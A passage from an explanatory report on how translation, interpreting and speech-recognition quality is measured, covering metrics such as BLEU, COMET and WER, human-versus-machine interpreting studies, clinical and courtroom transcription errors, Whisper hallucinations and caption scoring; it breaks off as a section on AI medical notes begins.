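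Old and new metrics were both in use in 2026. Li and Ray still describe WER as the standard metric for speech recognition. WMT's competition between translation metrics used BLEU, spBLEU, chrF, BERTScore, COMET-22 and a similar metric called YiSi-1 as baselines, along with four language models acting as judges, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The best LLM judges matched human scores more closely than the older metrics did, and Tencent's team used one as its main measure. Researchers who work on medical text often combine several types of metric. AlMannaa and colleagues used a word-matching metric called METEOR, BERTScore, entailment and an LLM judge, because each measured something different.

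The meaning of "reference" has also changed. In WMT's 2026 competition, some language pairs had no references, and the rest used machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. Any metric that counts matching words could therefore give a higher score to a system that resembles the one that produced the reference.

WMT also added a task in which software must detect whether a translated passage contains any errors, with the aim of finding passages that someone could publish without a human check. An engineer who gets a misleading score while comparing two systems may choose the worse one and discover the mistake in a later test. But if software wrongly labels a translated discharge letter as error-free, the patient may receive it without anyone having checked it.

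## Do translation metrics agree with professional translators and interpreters?

Researchers test a translation metric by comparing its scores with human judgements, so the result depends on who the judges are and what they are shown. For written translation, the better metrics can agree with professional translators more closely than untrained raters do. Agreement is weaker for live interpreting, partly because good interpreters leave things out on purpose and most metrics can't distinguish a sensible omission from a careless one.

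### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their software had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. They defined parity as no significant difference between the scores that human raters gave the software and the professional translators, so the dispute that followed was mainly about how people should judge a translation. Downie and Moorkens incorrectly describe automatic scores such as BLEU as the basis of the claim.

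Microsoft's raters had scored sentences in isolation. Suppose a Chinese news story reports that a bank's chairwoman has resigned, and the next sentence leaves out the subject, as Chinese allows. "He blamed poor health" would be an acceptable translation on its own. Only someone who had read the previous sentence would know that the pronoun should be "she".

Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk published *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translations. The professionals had no significant preference when they judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, but they preferred the human translations when they judged whole documents.

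Läubli and colleagues followed this with a longer reassessment in 2020. As Downie and Moorkens recount, it found significantly fewer errors in the human translations, which Microsoft's own paper had also noted. The software is long out of date, so the dispute is poor evidence about how well current systems translate news. The problem with isolated sentences remains, and it applies to metrics as well as people, because a metric that compares one translated sentence with one source sentence also has no information about the chairwoman.

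### Counting errors by severity

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google gave professional translators the whole document and asked them to mark every error, with its type and severity. The framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), turns these marks into a weighted score. The translations came from the best systems in WMT's 2020 competition, which crowd workers had already rated.

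The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers', and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output. But some metrics built on language models matched the professionals' judgments more closely than the crowd workers did. That result is a good argument for the engineers' approach, at least for written translation. If a company can't afford professional annotators, a good metric may be a better substitute than untrained crowd workers.

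Freitag's team counted a major error as five minor ones. According to *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026), they had tried weights from one to ten, and five gave the most stable ranking of systems. Stability is a sensible reason to choose a weight for a competition, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one.

Ding asked ten practising interpreters how many minor errors would equal one major error in their effect on communication. Five was both the most common answer and the median. The poll was informal, and the answer would presumably vary with the setting. Few doctors would accept that reversing a patient's statement about warfarin is only as bad as choosing five slightly imprecise adjectives.

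### Five systems against 26 interpreters

Ding, who teaches interpreting at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, used this weighting to compare five commercial interpreting systems with 14 professionals, who had 3 to 20 years of experience, and 12 advanced students. The systems were Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao, but Ding reports their results only as Systems A to E, in random order.

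Everyone interpreted from English into Chinese. The prepared material was a speech on AI that Rishi Sunak gave as UK prime minister in 2023. The spontaneous material was an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Ding slowed both recordings by 10% and took two consecutive parts from each.

Two experienced conference interpreters, one of them Ding, did the scoring. They divided each part into about 25 segments, each with one key message. An error was *major* if it distorted, contradicted or omitted the key message, and *minor* if it made the rendering less precise but the message survived. The score is then

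major-equivalent errors = major errors + minor errors / 5

and a lower score is better. In the second part of the speech, for example, System B made four major distortions and one major omission. It also made ten minor errors, nine of which were small shifts in meaning. Its score was 5 + 10/5 = 7.0.

The numbers in brackets show how many of the 26 people each system beat.

| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
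|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| System E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| System C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| System D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| System A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |
| Professionals, average | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students, average | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |

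System B did better than the average professional on the speech and much worse on the interview. Including the students makes it look slightly better. Of the 14 professionals, it beat ten on one part of the speech and nine on the other, but only one on each part of the interview.

Professionals, students and the two weakest systems all made fewer errors on the interview than on the speech, on average. Only the three best systems made more, possibly because the speech had more information in each sentence, which overloads a person but not a good system, while the interview depended more on context.

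Some of the conditions favoured the software. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived, whereas someone hired for a prime minister's speech might have been able to read the speech beforehand. Both speakers also had standard native accents. For half of the human renditions of each part, though, the interpreter had a live transcript on screen. System B beat all 13 interpreters who worked on the first part of the speech without a transcript, and nine of the 13 who had one.

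The choice of weight made little difference. Ding recalculated the results with weights of three and ten, and again with minor errors left out. System B still beat 15 to 22 people on the speech and three to six on the interview.

A more serious limitation is that the study used only one recording of each kind. The interview was spontaneous, but it also differed from the speech in its speaker, its speed and its back-and-forth between two people, and the study can't separate these effects. The raters also knew some of the interpreters, and could probably recognize the worst machine output even though the transcripts were anonymous. Ding ran the systems in February 2026, so newer versions may do better.

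Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021), in *Towards the evaluation of automatic simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective*, had found a different pattern. Four of their five speeches were impromptu, yet raters gave Microsoft's system slightly higher marks than professional interpreters for how much information it conveyed, and lower marks for being easy to understand. The study is weak evidence against Ding's result because it used five two-minute extracts, one interpreter for each, and a different language pair (English to Italian). It does suggest that software can keep a lot of the information in spontaneous speech if the material suits it.

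Most of the professionals' work is closer to the interview. Thirteen of the 14 told Ding that their usual assignments were mostly unscripted speech or an even mix of scripted and unscripted speech.

### Similar scores, different errors

People and software made different mistakes even when their scores were close. The eight best human renditions of the second part of the speech scored between 4.0 and 7.6, and System B's 7.0 falls within that range. The table breaks down those scores.

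| Errors in part 2 of the speech | System B | Eight best human renditions, average |
|---|---|---|
| Major distortions | 4 | 1.2 |
| Minor shifts in meaning | 9 | 2.4 |
| Minor omissions | 0 | 5.9 |
| Items missing from lists | 0 | 4.5 |

At one point Sunak listed three effects of AI, "the growth it will catalyse, the jobs it will create" and the change it can deliver. Interpreters often dropped at least one of these, while the best systems generally kept all three.

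The contrast was sharper in the first part of the interview. The three best systems averaged 11 major distortions and 0.33 major omissions. The four people whose scores were closest to theirs averaged 5.75 distortions and 5.5 omissions.

Some of the distortions were strange. Amodei's interviewer replied "Not at all" to "thank you for having me", and System B merged the two turns into thanks for not making the speaker attend in person. When Amodei said that the "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. System E translated "engineering leads" at Anthropic as leaks of engineering information, followed by a question about who was responsible. A listener might guess that something was wrong with the first two, but the third sounds like a report of a real leak.

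Ding argues that distortions are riskier than omissions because they leave the listener with false information and no warning. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it on listeners, and some omissions have the same effect. For example, an interpreter who leaves out "unless you are pregnant" from advice about a medicine also misleads the listener without warning.

The gap between System B and the best interpreters depends on how much weight omissions get. Court interpreters' codes forbid omissions, including those Ding treats as minor. Readers can use Ding's published counts to recalculate the score under a stricter rule. Each minor error reclassified as major would add 0.8 to the score, because it would count as 1 instead of 0.2.

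- **If every omission were major**, the eight best human scores would rise to between 9.0 and 20.2. System B had no minor omissions, so it would stay at 7.0 and beat all 26 people.
- **If every minor shift in meaning were major too**, System B would rise to 14.2, and at least four of the eight would beat it.

A rule that was strict only about omissions would therefore make the software look better than any interpreter in the study, even though the software made four major distortions in about seven minutes. If the rule were equally strict about distortions, the software would return to roughly its original standing.

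The raters also criticized most systems for carrying the speaker's fillers and repetitions over into Chinese in the interview, as in "You know, I think, I think, you know, we probably". Ding classifies this as a fault in the quality of the Chinese, because a good conference interpreter would tidy it up. Court interpreters, however, are required to keep fillers and repetitions. These faults didn't affect the error score, but they show that professional raters from one branch of interpreting can't simply set the standard for another.

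### When condensing counts as loss

Metrics designed for written translation can undervalue interpreters' work. *Automatic Estimation of Simultaneous Interpreter Performance* (2018) warned that BLEU could give interpreters artificially low scores because they generalize, omit and rephrase to save time. It used METEOR instead, which gives credit for paraphrases.

Wein and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*, studied speeches that members of the European Parliament had read aloud in Italian. They compared the live English interpretation of 590 sentences with Google Translate's version of a transcript. Google Translate scored higher on average on five metrics, including BLEU and COMET. The comparison favored the software, which had the complete text and no time pressure, but it was useful for finding out what lowers an interpreter's score.

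To isolate the effect of condensing, Wein and colleagues had a language model summarize the machine translations, then scored the summaries with MetricX, a metric trained on human scores. The average fell from 0.735 for the original translations to 0.682 for the summaries. For sentences cut to a quarter of the reference's length or less, it was 0.546. When the language model paraphrased the translations instead, the average rose slightly, to 0.759, so MetricX evidently penalized the shortening rather than the rewording.

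They argue that a metric should not lower the score for a summary that loses no meaning, but they acknowledge that some of their summaries may have lost meaning. A sentence cut to a quarter of its length very probably lost some, so part of the drop in scores may be correct.

An example from Wein and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish summarizing a speech from losing part of its meaning. A speaker from Veneto blamed local politicians and organized crime for the waste crisis in Naples, arguing that Veneto had recycled for years without any trouble. The interpreter kept the accusation and dropped the comparison with Veneto. Wein and colleagues present this as summarization, and MetricX scored it at 0.649, against 0.771 for the machine translation. The lower score seems fair, because a delegate who heard only the accusation would have missed the speaker's evidence for it.

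People also rated the interpreters lower. Two fluent English speakers found that 350 of the 590 interpreted sentences did not convey the full meaning, compared with 133 of the machine translations. Many of the 350 were real failures, and Wein and colleagues advise against using the interpretations as references. The rating scale contributed to the gap, though. The highest of its four grades, "All", required every nuance, so an interpreter who rightly left out inessential content could get at most the second-highest, "Most".

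Engineers can partly correct a metric by training it on judgements of interpreting. COMET's scores correlated at 0.62 with two raters' judgements of meaning. When Wein and colleagues trained a version of MetricX on some of the ratings and tested it on the rest, the correlation was 0.70. They needed only a few hundred sentences. But the raters were not interpreters, and they compared the English renderings with an English reference instead of the Italian original. The new metric agrees better with those two raters, but training on conference interpreters' judgements might have produced a different metric.

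Newer comparisons that measure coverage have the same ambiguity. *Comparing machine and human simultaneous interpreting* (Pan and Seeber, 2026) tested four systems and professional interpreters in five target languages. Ding reports that the software had higher median coverage than the interpreters, but Pan and Seeber cautioned that the measure can count condensing by professionals as omission. They used re-enacted scenes from prepared conference discussions, which is also where Ding found software most competitive.

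Severity weighting can reduce the problem. In *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (2026), Ioannidis compared one interpreter with AI translation of English speeches into Greek. According to Ding, the interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and the software made 28. The gap was much smaller for major errors alone, at 1.9 per thousand words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the software.

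Some omissions by interpreters are mistakes rather than skilled condensing. In Ding's study, the eight best human renditions of the second part of Sunak's speech averaged 1.5 major omissions and 10.4 minor ones, while the eight worst averaged 9.0 and 19.3. Both groups left a lot out, but the weaker interpreters lost key messages six times as often. A coverage score that ignored importance would understate the difference between the groups.

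Some engineers now want their systems to condense what speakers say. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes current speech translation as accurate but "rather static", because it doesn't adapt to the situation as interpreters do. In *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation*, Zhang, Yang and Nakamura (2026) let a language model drop material and divide long sentences into shorter units that it could translate sooner. Using both options together improved the balance between fluency and delay. If such systems become common, metrics that penalize every omission will give misleading scores to software as well as to human interpreters.

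### Translators and interpreters as judges

Professional translators and interpreters don't always agree with each other. *An Automatic Quality Metric for Evaluating Simultaneous Interpretation* (Makinae, Sudoh and colleagues, 2024) deals with English and Japanese, which put words in very different orders. A written Japanese translation of a sentence about companies that commit fraud "every year" might begin with those words. An interpreter who waited for them would fall behind, so she follows the English order as far as she can.

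In earlier work, Makinae and colleagues hired a translation evaluator and an interpreting evaluator to mark the same kind of output. The translation evaluator marked it down for following the English word order, which sounded unnatural, but the interpreting evaluator didn't. A metric trained on the translation evaluator's marks would give higher scores to renderings that no interpreter could produce in time.

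They also compared automatic scores with the error scores that a professional interpreter gave to 25 long passages from a press conference. If a metric agreed with her, high metric scores would go with low error scores, and the correlation would be close to −1. The correlation was 0.11 for BERTScore and 0.16 for a version of COMET that needs no reference. A score based on word order did better, at −0.50. With only 25 passages and one judge, these figures are too imprecise to show that the first two metrics are useless, but they give no reason to rely on either for interpreting.

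Other attempts have had more success. *Speech to speech assessment vs text based assessment* (2025) describes a measure that combines the sound of an interpretation with its text. It accounts for about 47% of the variance in human scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.69, which is similar to the result for Wein and colleagues' retrained metric.

Disagreement among human raters may limit how high such figures can go. In *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Wang and Fantinuoli (2024) asked nine professional interpreters and nine other bilingual people to rate the accuracy of human and machine interpreting from English into Spanish. Agreement between them was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.096. The figure may be low partly because kappa normally treats a 4 and a 5 on a six-point scale as a complete disagreement.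 Even so, no metric could closely match all 18 raters.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviSI*, propose an LLM judge that uses criteria developed with professional interpreters. The judge collects evidence from the source, checks each suspected error and removes duplicates before a fixed formula produces the score. They say that BLEU and COMET may not reliably distinguish a faithful adaptation from an error in meaning. Most of them work for Huawei. With their approach, an interpreter who disagrees with a verdict can at least see which criterion produced it.

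### Can anyone measure quality outside the situation?

Downie and Moorkens argue that the same choice can be good or bad interpreting depending on where it happens, so even a better metric can't establish whether the interpreting was adequate if it's calculated from the texts alone.

Downie and Moorkens take one example from church services. A researcher found that interpreters routinely added linking words to help the congregation follow the sermon, but the researchers in another study of similar services counted such additions as errors. Downie and Moorkens conclude that counting errors without describing the context is a methodological weakness. They think evaluators should first measure how far the interpreting achieved its purpose in that situation.

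Metrics agree better with people who follow a detailed rubric, and Downie and Moorkens think this is because the rubric leaves out the social side of interpreting and so makes people judge more like machines. Most engineers would instead take the agreement as a sign that the rubric makes human judgement more objective. Downie and Moorkens' explanation is a fair warning about reading too much into a high correlation, but a rubric can also direct attention to the listener. The detailed codebook that Ding's raters followed asked them whether a listener would come away with the wrong idea.

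Ding's results support the claim that quality depends on the situation, since System B ranked near the top for a speech and near the bottom for an interview. Ding found this by counting errors, however, and the counts were informative because each kind of material was counted separately. System B's average score across all four parts would be about 11.5, which doesn't describe its performance on either the speech or the interview.

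The medical studies that Downie and Moorkens recommend as models also involve measurement. In one, the researchers rated how much each change in meaning would matter in a specific clinical situation, which is a form of severity weighting with weights chosen for the setting.

Downie and Moorkens's argument is strong against using one score for every purpose but much weaker against measurement in general. They would let researchers use metrics to compare systems, to get a first impression of an interpreter's difficulties and to look for patterns in large collections of interpreting. But they conclude more broadly that the search for a quick, repeatable and automatic evaluation fails because interpreted situations are not repeatable. By that reasoning, certification exams for court interpreters would also fail, because candidates interpret a script with no defendant in the room. Courts still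 have good reason to prefer interpreters who passed, even though an exam mark can't predict how someone will do in a particular trial.

Judging interpreting by whether it achieved its purpose can also miss unfaithful interpreting. Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to agree to an operation, and the interpreter leaves out a rare but serious risk that the surgeon mentioned. The patient agrees, so the interpreting achieved the surgeon's purpose, but the patient consented without knowing the risk. Only a comparison with what the surgeon said would reveal the omission.

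People in the same encounter can also disagree about how well it went. Downie and Moorkens cite a study of translation apps in which patients were much more satisfied than the medical staff. The patients may have been grateful for any help, or the staff may have noticed errors the patients couldn't. In a trial, the two sides want opposite outcomes, so the only shared purpose to measure is letting everyone understand what was said.

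A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that people can use the interpreting. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, calls this the "accuracy illusion": some systems approach human performance on benchmarks but don't support a smooth conversation. Ding's comparison has this gap because it left out delay, delivery and the way some systems rewrite their on-screen text while the speaker is still talking. It could therefore give a high score to an accurate rendering that arrived after the listener had already answered.

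## Does word error rate track harm in clinics and courts?

In medical conversations, word error rate (WER) is only weakly related to whether a transcription error could mislead a clinician. There is less evidence for courts, because tests on legal speech have mostly counted wrong words without assessing how the errors affected the testimony.

### 298 transcription errors, judged by two clinicians

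The main clinical evidence comes from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, a telehealth company whose software phones patients after cataract surgery to ask about their recovery. If the software mishears an answer, the error can affect the rest of the call before a clinician sees it.

The researchers took patients' remarks from 21 of these calls and 21 mock primary care consultations, all transcribed by commercial speech recognizers. They discarded the remarks that the software had transcribed perfectly and kept 298 pairs, each with the patient's real words and the faulty transcript. Two ophthalmologists then decided whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Their instructions included these examples:

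- **0, no change:** "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "not painful, just bit gritty that's all".
- **1, a change with minimal clinical impact:** a patient who smokes occasionally but doesn't vape appears to do both.
- **2, a change with significant clinical impact:** "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "Well it's painful".

The ophthalmologists gave the same label to 79% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.54. Most of their disagreements were between 0 and 1. They then met and agreed on a final label for each pair, most often 0.

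Ellis and colleagues compared these labels with 28 automatic metrics using Kendall's tau, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. A metric with many possible scores usually can't reach 1 against only three labels. The table omits minus signs, which depend only on whether a metric's high scores are good or bad.

| Metric | Kendall's tau with the clinicians' labels |
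|---|---|
| BLEU (sequences of up to four words) | 0.13 |
| WER | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 |
| chrF | 0.29 |
| Best entailment score | 0.42 |

On average, WER was about 15 percentage points higher for errors with a significant impact than for harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped too much for WER to identify the harmful ones.

In one mock consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient answered "Not throat" and described a feeling in the lips. The software transcribed "Not throat" as "not so", which leaves it unclear whether the throat was affected. The WER was 12%, but the clinicians labelled the error significant. Another patient, asked about nausea and vomiting, said "been feeling fine actually", which the software transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually".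 The WER was 33%, but the clinicians saw no change in meaning. The first transcript scored better than the second on all 28 metrics, including the best entailment score.

The study left out perfectly transcribed remarks, which probably made WER look worse than it would in ordinary use. Those are the easiest cases, because a perfect transcript has a WER of zero and does no harm. The study is good evidence that WER can't be used to pick out the dangerous errors among faulty transcripts, but it doesn't show that a hospital should be indifferent between a recognizer with a WER of 5% and one with 20%.

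### How many false alarms is one missed danger worth?

Ellis and colleagues then built an LLM judge to apply the clinicians' standard automatically. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GEPA, an optimization program that tests instructions on labelled examples, gives the model feedback on its wrong answers and has it propose better instructions. They used 218 pairs for this optimization, 30 to choose between versions and 50 for the final test.

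GEPA needs a score for every possible verdict. The researchers supplied the scores in a *cost matrix*:

| Clinicians' label | Verdict: no impact | Verdict: minimal | Verdict: significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impact | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Minimal | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Significant | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The lowest score, −1.2, is for treating a significant error as harmless. Treating a harmless error as significant scores −1.0, nearly as low. Compared with a correct verdict, the first mistake lowers the score by 2.7 points and the second by 2.2.

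Suppose a judge can't tell whether an error is harmless or significant, and *p* is the probability that it is significant. The average scores for two of the verdicts would be:

no impact: 1.2(1 − p) − 1.2p = 1.2 − 2.4p

minimal: 0.3(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.3 + 0.1p

"No impact" scores higher whenever p is below 36%, so a judge maximizing its score would pass an error with a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. If the penalty for a missed danger were −10 instead of −1.2, the cut-off would fall to about 8%.

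The real judge doesn't do this calculation, because the matrix only helped select its instructions. But someone still had to make a value judgement about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. A clinic with enough nurses to check every flagged call might prefer −10, while one whose staff have learned to ignore alarms might not.

The judge's final instructions also contain value judgements in words. They list "two days" becoming "two weeks" and "once a day" becoming "twice a day" as examples of minor errors. Many doctors would object to calling the second error minor if the patient was describing how often she took a medicine.

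### Whose standard the judge learned

On the 50 test pairs, the judge matched the agreed labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. One clinician's original labels matched the agreed ones 94% of the time and the other's 80%. Ellis and colleagues call the judge's performance comparable to a human expert's. But the two clinicians chose the agreed labels together, so their percentages partly show whose opinion prevailed when they disagreed.

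The judge's kappa was 0.71 with the first clinician and 0.50 with the second. The second figure is about the same as the clinicians' kappa with each other (0.51). The judge had learned a standard close to the first clinician's. If more of the disagreements had been resolved in the second clinician's favor, the same method would presumably have produced a different judge.

The test was also small. A score of 90% means five wrong verdicts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 96%. Both annotators were eye specialists, although more than half of the pairs came from primary care. Ufonia has a commercial interest in a cheap safety test. It can't share its patients' calls, but the researchers published the labelled mock consultations, so other doctors could relabel them.

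*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as one reason for a new metric that treats severity differently. The metric separates errors that affect only the wording, those that affect how someone takes the remark, and those that change the outcome, such as a decision. The worst error mostly determines the score, and further errors can add less than a third of a point on a scale that runs to about 2.3. No number of trivial errors can therefore outweigh one that changes a decision, whereas in Ding's study of interpreters, five minor errors equalled one major error. SITAR is a small model trained on scores produced with an LLM's help, so it would still need testing against the judgement of doctors or lawyers.

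### Broken-off sentences in testimony

The clinical judge's instructions classify a missing "um" or "uh" as harmless. That is reasonable for a call about a gritty eye but not for testimony, where hesitation can be evidence.

Hesitations can also cause errors in the words around them. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's Whisper whose developers claim it detects fillers almost perfectly. One speaker said "I don't know", broke off, and began again with "pop culture is". The software joined the fragments into "I don't know what pop culture is". Another speaker said "I were like", broke off, and continued with "just messing about". The software transcribed this as "I don't like just messing about".

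Each transcript is a tidy sentence that makes a claim the speaker never made. If a suspect had used the second phrase to explain a fight, the police would have a record of him saying he didn't like messing about. About 30% of the software's deletions occurred where speakers hesitated, repeated themselves or broke off. Harrington and colleagues accept that these deletions may not matter in a readable summary, but they do in a strictly verbatim record.

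### Errors that look right

The speakers were 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents, some from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. They talked in a quiet room, each with his own microphone, so the conditions were better than in many courtrooms. Errors still affected about 10% of the content. The software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and turned "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, into "good monkey".

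Harrington and colleagues judged that 88.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning, while the clinicians in Ellis's study thought most errors were harmless. The results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Harrington's team of linguists counted "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that" as a change of meaning, though it would rarely alter a doctor's view of a patient. The same error could matter in a trial for handling stolen goods, where the verdict could depend on what the defendant knew at the time.

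A reader would notice an error like "good monkey", but 26.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like the original words. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

The study had no speakers with a standard accent, so it can't show how many of the errors were due to accent. However, Harrington's earlier work found worse performance for West Yorkshire speakers than for speakers of standard southern English. Human court reporters also mishear dialects, so a fair comparison would need their error rates.

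Courts often rely on a person to catch such mistakes. At a court described by Court News Ohio, a staff member reads the AI draft while listening to the recording, and Judge Andrew Ballard says that "nothing is certified straight from AI". This is sensible, but reading a draft can influence what someone hears. Harrington and her colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, still missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. In a pilot study by Harrington and Tompkinson, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. A pronoun error such as "both of you" for "both of us" could remove the speaker from the events he is describing.

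### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognizers sometimes invent whole sentences. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. They were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

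Whisper sometimes invents sentences that fit the conversation alarmingly well. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of 16 conversations. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added, "My wife, whom I loved so much."

Word error rate (WER) is badly suited to detecting words that a transcription system invents. It divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference transcript, so it is undefined for a stretch of silence, where the reference has no words. In a 10,000-word hearing, an invented ten-word confession would raise WER by only 0.1 percentage points.

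Later researchers have therefore tested recognizers on recordings without any speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that certain phrases kept recurring, so a program could find and delete them. That should work for stock phrases, but it wouldn't catch the sentence about the wife. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of all the recordings in Barański and colleagues' tests.

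The rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 87% for the same model. They reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), the newer recognizers Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR still wrote text for about 25% of noise-only files each. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, but they had compiled the test set themselves.

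Invented sentences seem to be rarer when people speak clearly and continuously. Harrington and colleagues found only one similar error, a 15-word passage that the software transcribed twice. But the three linguists couldn't make out 69 passages. The software produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking them as inaudible.

People also guess at what they hear. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee describes a recording in which police thought the speakers were discussing weights of drugs. An expert's transcript showed that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. Software can also add a false reference to drugs. One recognizer transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage" in a recording from a noisy pub.

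### Tests on court recordings

General-purpose recognizers performed poorly on legal speech in early tests. The University of Surrey gives examples from UK Supreme Court hearings, where "my lady" became "melody" and "inherent vice", a legal term, became "in your advice". In *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings* (2022), researchers adapted a recognizer using legal documents and 139 hours of hearings, which cut errors by up to 9% compared with leading commercial tools. *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) compared the output of commercial products with court reporters' transcripts and found error rates above 15%. These results are weak evidence of how current products perform.

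Ireland's Courts Service ran a more recent test on recordings from courthouses around the country. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 word errors. The Courts Service gave the WER as 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words would be just under 2%. Either figure is far better than the earlier results. Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents.

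The Irish system made about 20 errors per 1,000 words, four times as many as England's standard for Crown Court transcripts allows. However, the Courts Service wants to use it only for search, so that a judge can find an exchange in a five-hour recording and then listen to the audio. An error does little harm in that use unless it affects a word the judge searches for.

A speech recognizer can keep missing the same important terms. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026) found systematic errors of this kind in police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. The researchers used a small hand-checked sample to correct their estimates of how often keywords occurred. The correction helps someone studying thousands of calls, but it can't restore a word missing from one defendant's transcript.

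Some serious errors don't involve words. In a North Dakota dispute over AI transcripts, reported by GovTech, an opponent complained that the transcripts didn't identify the speakers. Standard WER ignores speaker labels, so such a transcript could still get a perfect score.

The Law Gazette reported in April 2026 that England's courts service plans to test the government's own system, Justice Transcribe, on Crown Court proceedings. The Ministry of Justice already uses it for probation meetings. Harrington and colleagues point out that the ministry's regular figures for that use cover the number of meetings and the estimated time saved, but not accuracy.

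### How television captions are scored

Broadcasters already use a score that takes the effect of each error into account. The NER model, as the University of Melbourne explains it, is a common way to measure the accuracy of live captions:

NER accuracy = (N − E − R) / N

N is the number of words spoken. E stands for edition errors, where the captions leave something out, and R for recognition errors, where they contain the wrong words. An evaluator weights each error by how much it affects a viewer's comprehension.

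If a serious error counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the faulty warfarin line, "I don't, uh, I do take the warfarin now", scores 89% because it has one serious error in nine words. The cleaned line, "I don't take the warfarin now", scores 100% because a viewer would understand it perfectly. WER ranked the faulty line above the cleaned one.

A court could use the same formula with different weights. It might count the missing "uh" as a minor error, or as a serious one if the witness's certainty was in dispute. Evaluators would have to judge what a juror or appeal judge might need from the transcript, which is harder than judging whether a viewer could follow the news.

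Captions with a good overall score can still contain dangerous errors. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, treats 98% as acceptable for live subtitles. With these weights, captions could contain 20 serious errors per 1,000 words and pass, so a court would also need a separate limit on serious errors. Scoring a programme can also take 10 to 15 times its length. At that rate, a five-hour hearing would take 50 to 75 hours to score, so a court could realistically check only samples by hand.

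## How does the definition of error change the error rate of AI medical notes?

Evaluators have to decide what counts as an error before they can weight errors by severity, and that decision can change the error rate of the same AI medical notes severalfold. Most of the disagreement is about conclusions in the note that nobody said aloud and facts from the conversation that the note leaves out.

### When an inference counts as a hallucination

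A man tells his doctor that he has had a burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals, and that he takes ibuprofen nearly every day. The doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the AI note lists "peptic ulcer disease".

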